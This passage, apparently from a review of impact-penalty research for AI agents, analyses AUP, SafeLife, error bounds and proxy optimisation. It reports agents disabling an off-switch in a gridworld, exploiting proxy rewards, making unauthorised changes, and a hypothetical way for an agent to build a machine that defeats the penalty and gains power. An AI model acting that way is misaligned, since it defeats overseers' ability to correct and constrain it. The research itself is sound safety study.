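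Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread. The levels are random and have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that RR and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to environments with many changing states.

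Turner and colleagues tested AUP there a year later. The agent earned reward either for making grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells, but not for leaving the existing green patterns alone. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input. The autoencoder reduced each view of the board to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward, because learning to pursue a random reward over billions of states would have taken far too long. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue the autoencoder's reward and then trained on the task, usually for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. There were no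 rollouts, so the penalty for delayed effects depended on what the Q-network had learned to predict.

The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Make patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Make patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
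| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

These reductions are large, given that nobody chose the auxiliary reward for any connection with green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to pursue, so almost any of them can reveal the damage. But the reduction varied a lot between tasks, and AUP wasn't always the best method. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more side effects than AUP when the agent had to remove red cells or make patterns among many green cells, although it reduced the task reward. Little changed in those levels without the agent, so the starting state was a good baseline. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

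In SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. This surprised the researchers, as more auxiliary rewards had given a better estimate of impact in the gridworlds. Compressing each view to more than one number also tended to increase side effects, probably because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. A penalty based on a crude goal that the agent had learned well seems to have worked better than one based on richer goals that it had learned badly.

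The results also depended on which random levels the agent trained on. In a separate set of runs on the easiest pattern task, an agent with the same default settings caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though even the worst AUP settings did better than no penalty. The main experiment tested every agent on the levels it had trained on, so the table doesn't show how well the penalty would work on a new level.

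A theorem in the same paper shows a further limit on what AUP measures. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another and back, taking at most k steps each way. For any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the change in attainable value is at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

SafeLife used γ = 0.97, so a change that the agent can undo in one step alters an auxiliary value by at most 1, one that takes ten steps to undo alters it by at most about 8.8, and an irreversible one alters it by at most about 33. Designers usually want the limit to be lower for changes that are easier to undo, because this lets the agent move a crate and put it back later. But the same limit applies even if the crate blocks a fire exit in the meantime. Turner and colleagues also warn that AUP may miss effects far from the agent, which may never affect its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals.

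### Can language-model agents predict their own effects?

Language-model agents now send emails, edit databases and change running software. An impact penalty for such an agent would need a prediction of what an action will change, compared with what would happen without the action. Several of the experiments below tested such predictions, though none used impact penalties.

Task success is a poor substitute for these predictions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous.

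An agent can't see some effects of its actions even after they happen. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a copy of a company's IT system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one example, an agent must assign two pieces of equipment to an employee who has the right security clearance for both. One workflow lowers an employee's clearance when they hold more than three items. Another then takes away every item that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent receives only messages that its assignments succeeded. An impact measure based on those messages would count two small changes and miss the loss of clearance and equipment.

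Gupta and colleagues found that frontier models consistently failed to predict such chains of effects. Showing the agents a log of every change to the database raised their success rate by up to seven times. However, the log arrives after the action, and a penalty has to influence the agent's choice before it acts. Many companies also don't give agents access to such logs.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) uses a comparison with the same structure as an inaction baseline. A model reads the code of a small software service, such as a bank ledger, and is told about one change to the code or the stored data. It then predicts the service's responses to 40 later requests. Zhang ran each service with and without the change to identify exactly which responses differed, and found 2,476 affected responses across 255 scenarios.

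When the four models could see the correct answers to earlier requests, they correctly predicted between 54.3% and 61.7% of the affected responses. When they had only their own earlier predictions, or none, they correctly predicted between 23.2% and 33.2%. Using their own predictions, they got every response right in at most 1.2% of scenarios. A penalty calculated before an action would also have to be calculated without the correct answers.

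A program that ignored the change predicted 75.7% of all responses correctly, more than any of the models, because most responses stayed the same, but it predicted none of the affected responses correctly. An impact estimator that always outputs "no impact" can therefore look very accurate unless its designers test it on cases where something changes.

In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose an action and predict everything that would change before their next decision. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses changes or invents them. A correct prediction had to give both what changed and its new value. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.59 on this task, and between 0.23 and 0.59 when predicting what a different past action would have led to, which is similar to what a stepwise baseline requires. No model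 scored above 0.23 when predicting the world 48 time units ahead, so the long rollouts needed to catch delayed effects would be especially unreliable.

The models were better at predicting which rules would take effect than at predicting the resulting values. When they had only loose descriptions of the rules and no feedback, they scored 0.28 to 0.50 for the rules but only 0.03 to 0.15 for the values. A penalty has to account for those values, because the same rule may produce a small change or a disaster.

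An agent may also make the same mistake in its prediction as in its plan. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) had three open models imagine the result of each candidate action in a text-based household before choosing one. The models described impossible actions as successful 86%, 25% and 27% of the time. The two larger models were best at recognising an impossible action when they had already ranked it last without imagining any results. Across 1,590 decisions, showing the models the true results improved the accuracy of their choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points.

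If side effects follow the same pattern, an agent that overlooks a vase when planning a route will probably leave it out of its impact estimate too. A separate estimator could help if it had more knowledge than the agent. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 5 points when it used predictions from one of the larger models. Chen and Chen tested the two larger models together in only one direction, and the model given the other's knowledge did not improve.

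Training can improve these predictions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training a model to predict its environment's responses raised the accuracy of its predictions during tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. These figures cover only the turns in which the model's output included a prediction, so they exclude effects it made no prediction about. Most of the other prediction tests used small or mid-sized models, and stronger models may well do better.

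Designers can avoid some of the guesswork by labeling each tool with its effects. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label every tool as one that only calculates, reads, makes a correctable change or makes an irreversible one. They classify tools by their consequences, so sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox. A program can then check whether an agent asked for confirmation before every irreversible action, without predicting anything.

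Small models trained on tasks with these tools learned to take care with the tools they had practised on. This carried over only partly to new tools, because the models had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. Four labels also can't record how large an effect is. Each label describes the tool itself and leaves out the indirect effects of using it. In Gupta and colleagues' example, assigning equipment would probably be labelled a correctable change, even though it causes the employee to lose their clearance.

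## Can a small measurement error make a catastrophic action the best one?

Any practical impact measure will contain some error from delayed effects, poor predictions or badly learned auxiliary values. If the error is small everywhere, it only slightly changes the highest total that any plan appears to earn. But it can still change which plan appears to earn the highest total, and the new plan may do far more damage than the old one.

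### A small change in value and a large change in plan

In the three-plan example at λ = 1.2, the modest plan totals 6.8 and the harmful plan 4.4. Suppose the harmful plan's impact is measured as 10.9 instead of 13. Its total becomes 20 − 1.2 × 10.9 = 6.92, and the agent switches to it. The switch raises the highest total by only 0.12 but raises the real impact of the agent's plan from 1 to 13. At λ = 1 the two plans tie at 7, so any underestimate of the harmful plan's impact, however small, makes it the best plan.

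Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved general versions of both claims while studying why language models trained by reinforcement learning can change their behaviour abruptly. If the reward for each step changes by at most ε, the optimal Q-values change by at most ε/(1 − γ). But if two actions tie for best, some arbitrarily small change in the reward will make the agent switch between them. Xu's proof adds a small amount to the Q-value of one tied action, then derives a reward function that produces the new Q-values and differs from the original by at most 1 + γ times the amount added. The choice of action is stable if the best action stays unique for all nearby reward functions.

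Xu also showed that the jumps disappear if the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly, because it then shifts gradually from one action to another. This makes the agent more predictable, but not necessarily safe. Suppose the agent chooses each of the three plans with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that plan's total. At λ = 1.2, it would choose the harmful plan about 8% of the time even with a perfect measure, and about 53% of the time if the measure reported an impact of 10.9.

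### How much the agent can lose

Let r be the penalised reward that the designers would give with a perfect impact measure, and r̂ the one the agent actually receives. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε at any step. For any policy π, let V(π) be its discounted total under r and V̂(π) its total under r̂. These totals can differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Now let π\* be the best policy under r and π̂ the best under r̂. Then

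V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ V̂(π\*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ V(π\*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest total under r̂. The other two steps each allow for the largest possible error in one policy's total. The agent's policy therefore falls short of the intended optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.996, an error of 0.01 per step allows a shortfall of 0.02/0.004 = 5, five times the reward for reaching the goal in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. Their episodes last only 20 steps, which limits the shortfall to about 0.39, but in an endless task it could reach 5.

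The full shortfall of 5 is possible. Suppose a safe routine earns 0.02 more per step than a harmful one under the intended reward. If the agent's reward is 0.01 per step too low for the safe routine and 0.01 too high for the harmful one, the two routines tie. The agent may then choose the harmful routine, which earns 0.02 less per step, or 5 less in total, under the intended reward.

The bound rules out a harmful plan only if its intended total is more than 5 below the best plan's. AUP might not create a gap that large, because its one-off penalty for a purely destructive action is at most λ, which is 0.67 by default. If the harmful plan earns as much task reward as the best plan, its total can therefore be at most 0.67 lower. For the bound to rule it out, ε would have to be below 0.67 × 0.004/2, or about 0.0013.

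An error of δ in the measured impact changes the reward by λδ, so raising the weight λ increases both the penalty and the error in the reward. In this example, δ must therefore be below (1 − γ)/2 = 0.002 at every weight. The limit would be even lower if the harm also brought extra task reward.

Other ways of comparing reward functions lead to similar bounds. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance between two rewards and bounds the loss from optimising one when the designers wanted the other. This loss falls to zero as the distance does, so some level of accuracy is good enough for a given environment. But the accuracy needed may be much higher than designers would guess from the size of the error.

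Some errors cancel because they affect every plan equally, as when the measure adds 3 to the impact of all three plans, including doing nothing. The agent's choice then stays the same. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in learned rewards, where part of the reward depends on the situation but not on the action. They compared fitting the rewards themselves with fitting the difference in reward between two actions in the same situation. With a finite set of candidate reward functions, fitting differences removed this source of error from their guarantee. With linear functions, neither method was always better, because differences can be harder to estimate.

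The analysis covers single decisions. Over several steps, an agent can choose which situations to enter, so an error shared by all the actions in one situation could still lead the agent to choose that situation.

### A margin for harmful actions

The bound above limits how much the agent can lose, but it doesn't give the weight that would keep the agent from choosing a harmful action. Overman and Bayati address this for their version of AUP, in which several overseers score every action. An overseer can be any function that produces a number, such as a smaller AI model or a simple rule. As in the original AUP, the measured impact is the sum of the differences between an action's scores and the scores for doing nothing.

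Suppose overseer i's score is never wrong by more than σᵢ, and let σ be the sum of these limits over all overseers. Each difference is between two scores that can both be wrong, so it can be off by up to 2σᵢ. Adding these maximum errors across overseers shows that the measured impact is within 2σ of its ideal value, which is Overman and Bayati's Lemma C.3.

For example, a single overseer scoring accurately would give doing nothing a 5 and a harmful action a 6, for a measured impact of 1. If it scores doing nothing 0.49 too high and the harmful action 0.49 too low, the scores become 5.49 and 5.51, and the measured impact falls to 0.02.

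Let κ now be the smallest impact that a perfect measure would give any harmful action. The actual measure gives every harmful action at least κ − 2σ. As before, B is the most task value that any action adds to doing nothing. Corollary C.4 then says that if κ is greater than 2σ, a weight of

λ = B/(κ − 2σ)

is enough to exclude every harmful action, provided that doing nothing is harmless and the agent settles ties in its favour. With B = 10 and κ = 1, the weights are as follows.

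| Total error σ | Least measured impact of a harmful action | Weight that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none |

The weight rises slowly at first and then very fast. At σ = 0.5, a harmful action may be indistinguishable from doing nothing, and the guarantee disappears. The action may still have a positive measured impact in practice, but the designers can't count on that.

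The guarantee covers only safety, and the agent may stop being useful at much smaller errors. The same errors can give a harmless action a measured impact of up to 2σ. At σ = 0.3 and a weight of 25, such an action could lose 25 × 0.6 = 15 to the penalty, more than the 10 that any action can gain. If σ is below κ/4, or 0.25 here, a harmless action that gains the full 10 is still worth taking at the weight that guarantees safety. Above that, the errors may lead the agent to do nothing, even when a valuable and harmless action is available.

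Adding overseers doesn't necessarily help. If ten overseers all notice the harm equally well and have equal errors, κ and σ both grow tenfold, so the guarantee requires the same accuracy from each overseer as before. If only one of the ten would notice the harm, κ stays the same while σ includes all ten errors. The corollary requires more accuracy than necessary here. If an overseer should see no difference between two actions, its errors can only increase the measured impact, because the formula uses absolute differences. The other nine overseers' errors therefore can't hide the harm, though they can make harmless actions look harmful.

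Overman and Bayati also cover harms of different sizes. If an action's measured impact is always at least c times the loss it causes, a weight of B/(cℓ) excludes every action with a loss of ℓ or more. With B = 10 and c = 1, excluding losses of 1 or more requires a weight of 10, and excluding losses of 0.1 or more requires 100. Designers who want to exclude only catastrophes can therefore use a lower weight, as long as a catastrophe's measured impact is in proportion to its damage.

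### When the harmful plan looks almost harmless

In the three-plan example, suppose the measure reports the harmful plan's impact as 2 instead of 13.

| Plan | Task value | Measured impact | Total at λ = 1.2 | Total at λ = 4 | Total at λ = 9 | Total at λ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 8 | 1 | 6.8 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| Harmful plan | 20 | 2 | 17.6 | 12 | 2 | −2 |

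The agent chooses the harmful plan at every weight below 10 and does nothing above that. It never chooses the modest plan, so no weight is both safe and useful. A hard limit of 5 worked when the measure was accurate, but it now allows the harmful plan, as does any other limit of 2 or more. With a limit between 1 and 2, the agent would still choose the modest plan, but the designers would have to set the limit very close to what the task needs. If the harmful plan's measured impact were 1 or less, any limit that excluded it would also exclude the modest plan.

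If the errors are smaller than this, the penalty can still keep the catastrophic plan from scoring highest, depending on the penalty's weight. The next table shows the effect of changing one plan's measured impact at a time while leaving the other correct.

| Weight λ | The agent chooses the harmful plan if its measured impact falls below | The agent gives up the modest plan if its measured impact rises above |
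|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 | 3, and chooses the harmful plan |
| 2 | 7 | 4, and does nothing |
| 4 | 4 | 2, and does nothing |
| 7 | 2.7 | 1.1, and does nothing |

At λ = 7, the agent will avoid the harmful plan even if the measure misses more than three-quarters of that plan's impact. But if the measure overestimates the modest plan's impact by as little as 0.15, the agent does no work. At λ = 1.2, overestimating the modest plan's impact can instead make the agent prefer the harmful plan. The penalty tolerates less error when the measure underestimates the harmful plan's impact and overestimates the modest plan's at the same time. With the errors from Lemma C.3, a weight that is both safe and useful is guaranteed to exist only while σ is below 1.5. At σ = 1.5, the measured impacts could be 10 for the harmful plan and 4 for the modest one, and both plans would earn 2 units of task value per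 unit of measured impact.

### Small on average

All these guarantees assume a limit on the error for every action, including actions that nobody has seen the agent take. Designers are more likely to know the average error on a sample of ordinary behaviour, which can be tiny even when the error for some actions is large.

Suppose one plan in 10,000 has an error of 1 and all the others have none. The mean squared error is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. An agent that chose plans at random would pick the mismeasured one once in 10,000 attempts on average. But if the error makes that plan look best, an agent that chooses the plan with the highest total will pick it every time.

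Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit of this kind for choosing among a language model's responses with an imperfect reward model. Let ε² now be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary responses. Let C measure how rare the desired response is. If the language model gives that response with probability 1/C, then for any method of choosing, there are cases in which the expected reward falls short of the best by at least

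¼ · √(C · ε²)

This holds for any C from 16 up to its value for the rarest response. With a typical error of 0.01 and a response that the model gives once in 10,000 times, the shortfall is ¼ × √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 0.25. This is 25 times the typical error, and no amount of computation can remove it.

Huang and colleagues' main example is Best-of-N, a method that samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. In the earlier example, where one plan in 10,000 has a large error, a sample of 100 plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, and a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance. They proved that Best-of-N gets worse once N passes a certain point. They saw this on school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with N and then fell while the reward model's scores stayed high. They also proposed a method that limits how much the selection can favour responses the original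 model rarely gives, and its accuracy did not fall as N grew.

### What happened when agents optimised the measure

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied the same problem in five environments. In each, a proxy reward rose and fell with the true reward during ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true aim was to shorten journeys. Agents trained on the proxy learned to stop autonomous cars on the slip roads. This sped up traffic on the motorway, but the cars behind the stopped cars waited indefinitely.

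The table gives the true reward, which the agents did not see during training. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Ordinary behaviour | Agent trained on the proxy | Agent with the best penalty for leaving ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin for diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
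| Language-model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five, optimising the proxy produced worse results than leaving the ordinary behaviour unchanged. These errors are in a task reward rather than an impact measure, but the agent optimises the task reward minus the penalty, so it has the same reason to exploit an error in either. Laidlaw and colleagues considered requiring the proxy to be within some fixed distance of the true reward everywhere, as the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound does, but rejected this because in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

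The last column shows that a penalty for leaving ordinary behaviour can help, and they proved a guarantee for one such penalty. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward during ordinary behaviour, and let G be the agent's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/ρ) · ( G − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

Here χ² measures how far the states and actions the agent visits differ from the ordinary ones. If an agent confines itself to a share p of ordinary behaviour, in the usual proportions, then χ² = 1/p − 1. With a correlation of 0.99 and p = 1/4, the agent must gain more than 0.24 standard deviations on the proxy before the formula guarantees any true improvement. With p = 1/10,000, it must gain more than 14. So even when a proxy is almost perfect on ordinary behaviour, the formula guarantees very little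 about rare behaviour.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation with the proxy. For states and actions that never occur in ordinary behaviour, the correlation sets no limit on how bad that reward could be. When the researchers tested against worst-case rewards, these agents did better than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. An impact penalty could use the same idea by assigning an unfamiliar plan the largest impact that the evidence allows, but the agent would then also avoid many harmless unfamiliar plans.

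### When ordinary behaviour is also an estimate

Keeping an agent close to ordinary behaviour works only if its designers know what ordinary behaviour is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent penalised for departing from a model that imitates trusted people. The baseline is the model's prediction of what those people would do, rather than inaction, and small errors in that prediction can matter a great deal.

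Suppose the trusted people never take some catastrophic action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitation still describes the people very well, and their KL divergence from it is only 0.005. If the agent copies the imitation exactly, its KL penalty is zero. But the agent then takes the catastrophic action once in 200 times, and its KL divergence from the trusted people is infinite.

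Cohen and colleagues argue that this is especially likely after something unprecedented happens. A cautious imitator can't confidently predict how people would act in a new kind of situation, so it assigns some probability to many simple behaviours. If one of them brings high reward, the agent can adopt it for a small penalty. The size of that penalty depends partly on the length of the shortest program that could describe the event and the agent's goal, but not directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple events less likely to be new, but the researchers proved that this protection grows extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned a language model and found an agent exploiting its imitator in this way. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody yet has a practical way to build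 the ideal version.

### How often large errors occur

Two measures with the same average error can differ greatly in how often their errors are very large. Kwa and colleagues found that this frequency matters even without a KL penalty. They modelled an agent that picks at random from the options whose measured value (the true value plus an independent error) is above a high threshold.

If the true value and the error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, about half of an unusually high score comes from the true value. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a much lighter one, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options then falls to that of options picked at random. An impact measure that occasionally misses nearly all of a huge impact would resemble the second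 case, even if it was very accurate the rest of the time.

Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the weight during use to control the long-run average rate of harm. They say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Whether designers can check the conditions

A small measurement error cannot make a catastrophic plan score best if the error is within a set limit for every plan and the catastrophic plan is worse than the best plan by more than errors of that size could make up for. Without that margin, even a tiny error can be enough to put the catastrophic plan first. If the error is small only on average, the catastrophic plan may be one of the few that the measure gets badly wrong.

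In a gridworld with a few dozen states, designers can check every state and action. In a larger world, they can only test a sample. If they test 10,000 randomly chosen plans and find no large errors, they can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 10,000 plans have one. An agent that compares a million plans could still have up to about 300 badly measured ones to choose from.

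## What changes when the agent becomes more capable?

A more capable agent can find and carry out plans that a weaker one couldn't. If some of these plans are harmful, a penalty weight that was high enough to exclude every harmful plan for the weaker agent may be too low for the stronger one. Greater capability can also change what the penalty measures.

### New plans and the threshold weight

Suppose, as in the three-plan example, that harmful plans have more measured impact than harmless ones. Each harmful plan then has a minimum weight, the smallest at which some harmless plan scores at least as well. The threshold weight has to exclude every harmful plan, so it equals the largest of these minimum weights. A new harmful plan doesn't change the minimum weights of the others, so it raises the threshold only if its own minimum is larger than all of theirs.

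In the example, the modest plan has a task value of 8 and a measured impact of 1, while the harmful plan has a task value of 20 and a measured impact of 13. Suppose the agent becomes able to carry out another harmful plan, with the same measured impact of 13 but a task value of 100. By the two-plan rule, this plan scores higher than the modest one at every weight below (100 − 8)/(13 − 1), or about 7.67. The agent still gives up the modest plan at a weight of 8, so the range of safe and useful weights shrinks from 1–8 to about 7.67–8.

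| Task value of the best harmful plan | Threshold weight | Safe and useful range | Agent's choice at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 to 8 | modest plan |
| 60 | 4.33 | 4.33 to 8 | modest plan |
| 100 | 7.67 | 7.67 to 8 | harmful plan |
| 120 | 9.23 | none | harmful plan |

No usable range of weights remains once the harmful plan's task value reaches 104. At a task value of 120, the designers need a weight of 120/13, or about 9.23, to exclude the harmful plan, but at that weight the agent does nothing. The penalty formula is the same in every row.

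If all task rewards grow by the same factor, designers can restore the agent's behaviour by raising λ by that factor. That doesn't work here because the modest plan's reward hasn't grown, so the agent still abandons that plan at λ = 8.

A new harmful plan can also raise the threshold even if it earns no more reward. If the agent found a way to gain the original 20 with a measured impact of 3 instead of 13, the threshold would rise from 1 to 6. The measurement of 3 might be accurate, or it might be one of the rare large errors that an agent is more likely to find as it compares more plans.

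Greater ability can also help. Suppose the agent that can gain 120 by causing harm also finds a harmless plan with a task value of 12 and a measured impact of 1. The threshold falls slightly, from 9.23 to 9, and the agent keeps working at any weight up to 12, so weights between 9 and 12 are again both safe and useful. Whether a more capable agent is harder to restrain therefore depends on which of its plans improve most.

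Designers who want a guarantee can't rely on such improvements. Overman and Bayati's sufficient weight, B/κ, compares harmful actions only with doing nothing. B is the most task value that any action adds, and κ is the smallest measured impact of a harmful action. As an agent gains new actions, B can only rise or stay the same, and κ can only fall or stay the same, so B/κ never goes down.

### A penalty that shrinks as power grows

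AUP's original formula divides the change in attainable reward by SCALE, the total reward that the agent could attain after doing nothing. A more powerful agent can attain more, so the same gain has a smaller measured impact. For example, an action that adds 5 has a measured impact of 0.5 if the agent could attain 10 after doing nothing, but only 0.05 if it could attain 100.

The stepwise baseline makes this worse, because each gain raises the baseline for the next comparison. Suppose the measure registers every gain in full. An agent that raises its attainable reward from 1 to 100 in a single action has a measured impact of 99. If it instead increases that reward by 10% at a time, it needs 49 actions, each with a measured impact of 0.1. The total is 4.9, about a twentieth as much for the same increase in power.

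Turner thought the last part of an agent's rise to power would be the most dangerous. An agent might go from attaining 50% of the maximum to attaining 90% by becoming more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 90% to 99% would probably involve taking power away from people. The original formula gives the first change a measured impact of 0.8 and the second only 0.1.

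An early version of AUP, from 2018, partly addressed this problem. It measured impact in units of a small reference action, such as using a little energy to make one paperclip. The agent recalculated the unit at every step but kept the smallest non-zero value it had found, so later growth in its power couldn't make the unit larger.

### Finer predictions in a chaotic world

An agent also becomes more capable by predicting the consequences of its actions in more detail. In a chaotic environment, this can make ordinary actions look drastic. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which changes the weather slightly and may eventually delay the conception of a child by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. An agent with a crude model of the world would not predict these effects.

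They also describe an agent that can calculate how its actions will alter the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If it measures impact by how much mass ends up in a different place, killing everyone on Earth counts as trivial compared with those changes in orbit.

Lindner and colleagues argue that better prediction strengthens an agent's incentive to do nothing. In the three-plan example, if more detailed predictions add 3 to the measured impact of every plan except doing nothing, the highest weight λ at which the agent is both safe and useful falls from 8 to 2. An agent that worked well at λ = 4 is no longer useful, which gives the designers a reason to lower the weight. But the measure may not distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane, so a weight low enough to permit ordinary movement can also permit serious side effects.

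New plans and better prediction can together leave no weight that is both safe and useful. If the best harmful plan's task value rises to 40, the bottom of the range rises from 1 to 2.67, while the top stays at 8. The extra measured impact alone would lower the top from 8 to 2 and leave the bottom at 1. With both changes, a weight would have to be above 2.67 to be safe and below 2 to be useful.

An agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them, so making it worse at prediction isn't a good solution. Designers could instead describe the world in less detail, so that the measure ignores individual air molecules. But Lindner and colleagues point out that chaotic effects would still appear in coarser descriptions, such as the weather in a particular city. An advanced agent might also revise its description of the world, and the designers would then lose control over how detailed it was.

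A more promising idea is to compare probabilities instead of individual futures. A robot's step across a room may determine whether it rains in a city on a particular day next year, but so may countless other small events. Once the measure averages over those events, the probability of rain is almost the same whether or not the robot moves. Lindner and colleagues took this idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, and as of 2021 knew of no concrete impact penalty that used it.

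Even with averaging, a measure could lose its meaning as an agent learns. Naiff and Goel compare this problem to a person who loses their religious faith and may no longer see private blasphemy as serious. An agent that revises its picture of the world could likewise stop counting changes that people still care about. It might even have an incentive to adopt a less accurate picture in which its plans have little impact. Naiff and Goel found almost no work on either problem.

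### Turner's revised penalty

In early 2020, Turner tried to adapt AUP for an agent far more capable than people. He started from a version with one auxiliary reward, worth 1 for every step the agent is switched on. An agent with more resources and fewer threats can usually survive longer, so this reward seemed a good way to track power. When the comparison looked a week ahead, this version appeared to penalise all the standard catastrophe scenarios.

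Turner then described a way round it. The agent builds a machine that watches its behaviour and, if the agent ever starts trying to survive for as long as possible, limits it to the survival prospects it had before. AUP calculates how well the agent could pursue survival if it tried, and the machine keeps that number constant. Because the agent pursues its actual task instead, the machine never has to act, and the agent can gain any amount of power.

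Turner's solution was to use the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward. An agent usually seeks power to do better at its own task, and this choice makes the penalty apply to any increase in its ability to earn the task reward. The agent actually maximises the task reward minus the penalty, but because the penalty only subtracts, the agent can never attain a higher total than the task reward it could attain without a penalty. Turner hoped that limiting growth in this attainable task reward would be enough to limit power-seeking.

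This created a new problem. A Q-value includes the reward for the next step, so the agent would incur a penalty just for doing its job. Turner therefore left out the immediate reward and compared only what the agent could attain afterwards. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to seek the task reward one step at a time.

Next, Turner replaced the denominator that grows with power. The new one is the amount that the agent would lose by doing nothing for a step instead of acting optimally. Finally, Turner stopped penalising losses, since an agent that chooses a cautious plan may reduce its own future reward and shouldn't incur a penalty for that. The result was

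λ · max( E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

V and Q now refer to the task reward, s is the current state, s_a is the state after action a, and s_∅ is the state after doing nothing. E is the expected value. If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is already optimal, the agent does nothing.

Turner checked the formula in Correction, the gridworld where an agent must disable its off-switch to reach a goal worth 1. The agent disabled the switch at every weight up to λ = 1 with the original one-step formula, but only up to λ = 0.125 with the revised formula.

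### What the revised formula penalises

That result looks like an eightfold improvement, but the formula suggests another explanation. When no action earns an immediate reward, the penalty for an action simplifies to

(λ/γ) · ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

The fraction is the action's improvement over doing nothing divided by the largest improvement available, so it is always 1 for the best action. The agent therefore incurs a penalty of about λ for every optimal step towards its goal, whether that step takes it along an empty corridor or disables an off-switch.

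If an agent has to take eight such steps before the one that earns the reward of 1, the penalties add up to about 8λ, and the trip stops being worthwhile when λ reaches about 1/8, the weight at which Turner's agent stopped disabling the switch. Above that weight, an agent in a corridor of the same length with no off-switch would also stay where it was, so the test can't show that the formula discourages resistance to shutdown in particular.

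Krakovna objected that an agent with this penalty would probably either do nothing or maximise its task reward, depending on the penalty's weight. The three-plan example shows why. Suppose the agent makes a single decision, none of the plans gives an immediate reward, and γ is close to 1. The modest plan improves on doing nothing by 8 and the harmful plan by 20, so their measured impacts are 8/20 = 0.4 and 20/20 = 1.

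| Plan | Task value | Revised measured impact | Total at λ = 5 | Total at λ = 15 | Total at λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 8 | 0.4 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful plan | 20 | 1 | 15 | 5 | −5 |

The agent chooses the harmful plan at every weight below 20 and does nothing above 20. The modest plan is never best, because the measured impact is now proportional to the task value that each plan adds. A task that gives reward at every step could avoid this problem, since the formula ignores immediate reward, but most useful work takes several steps to produce a reward.

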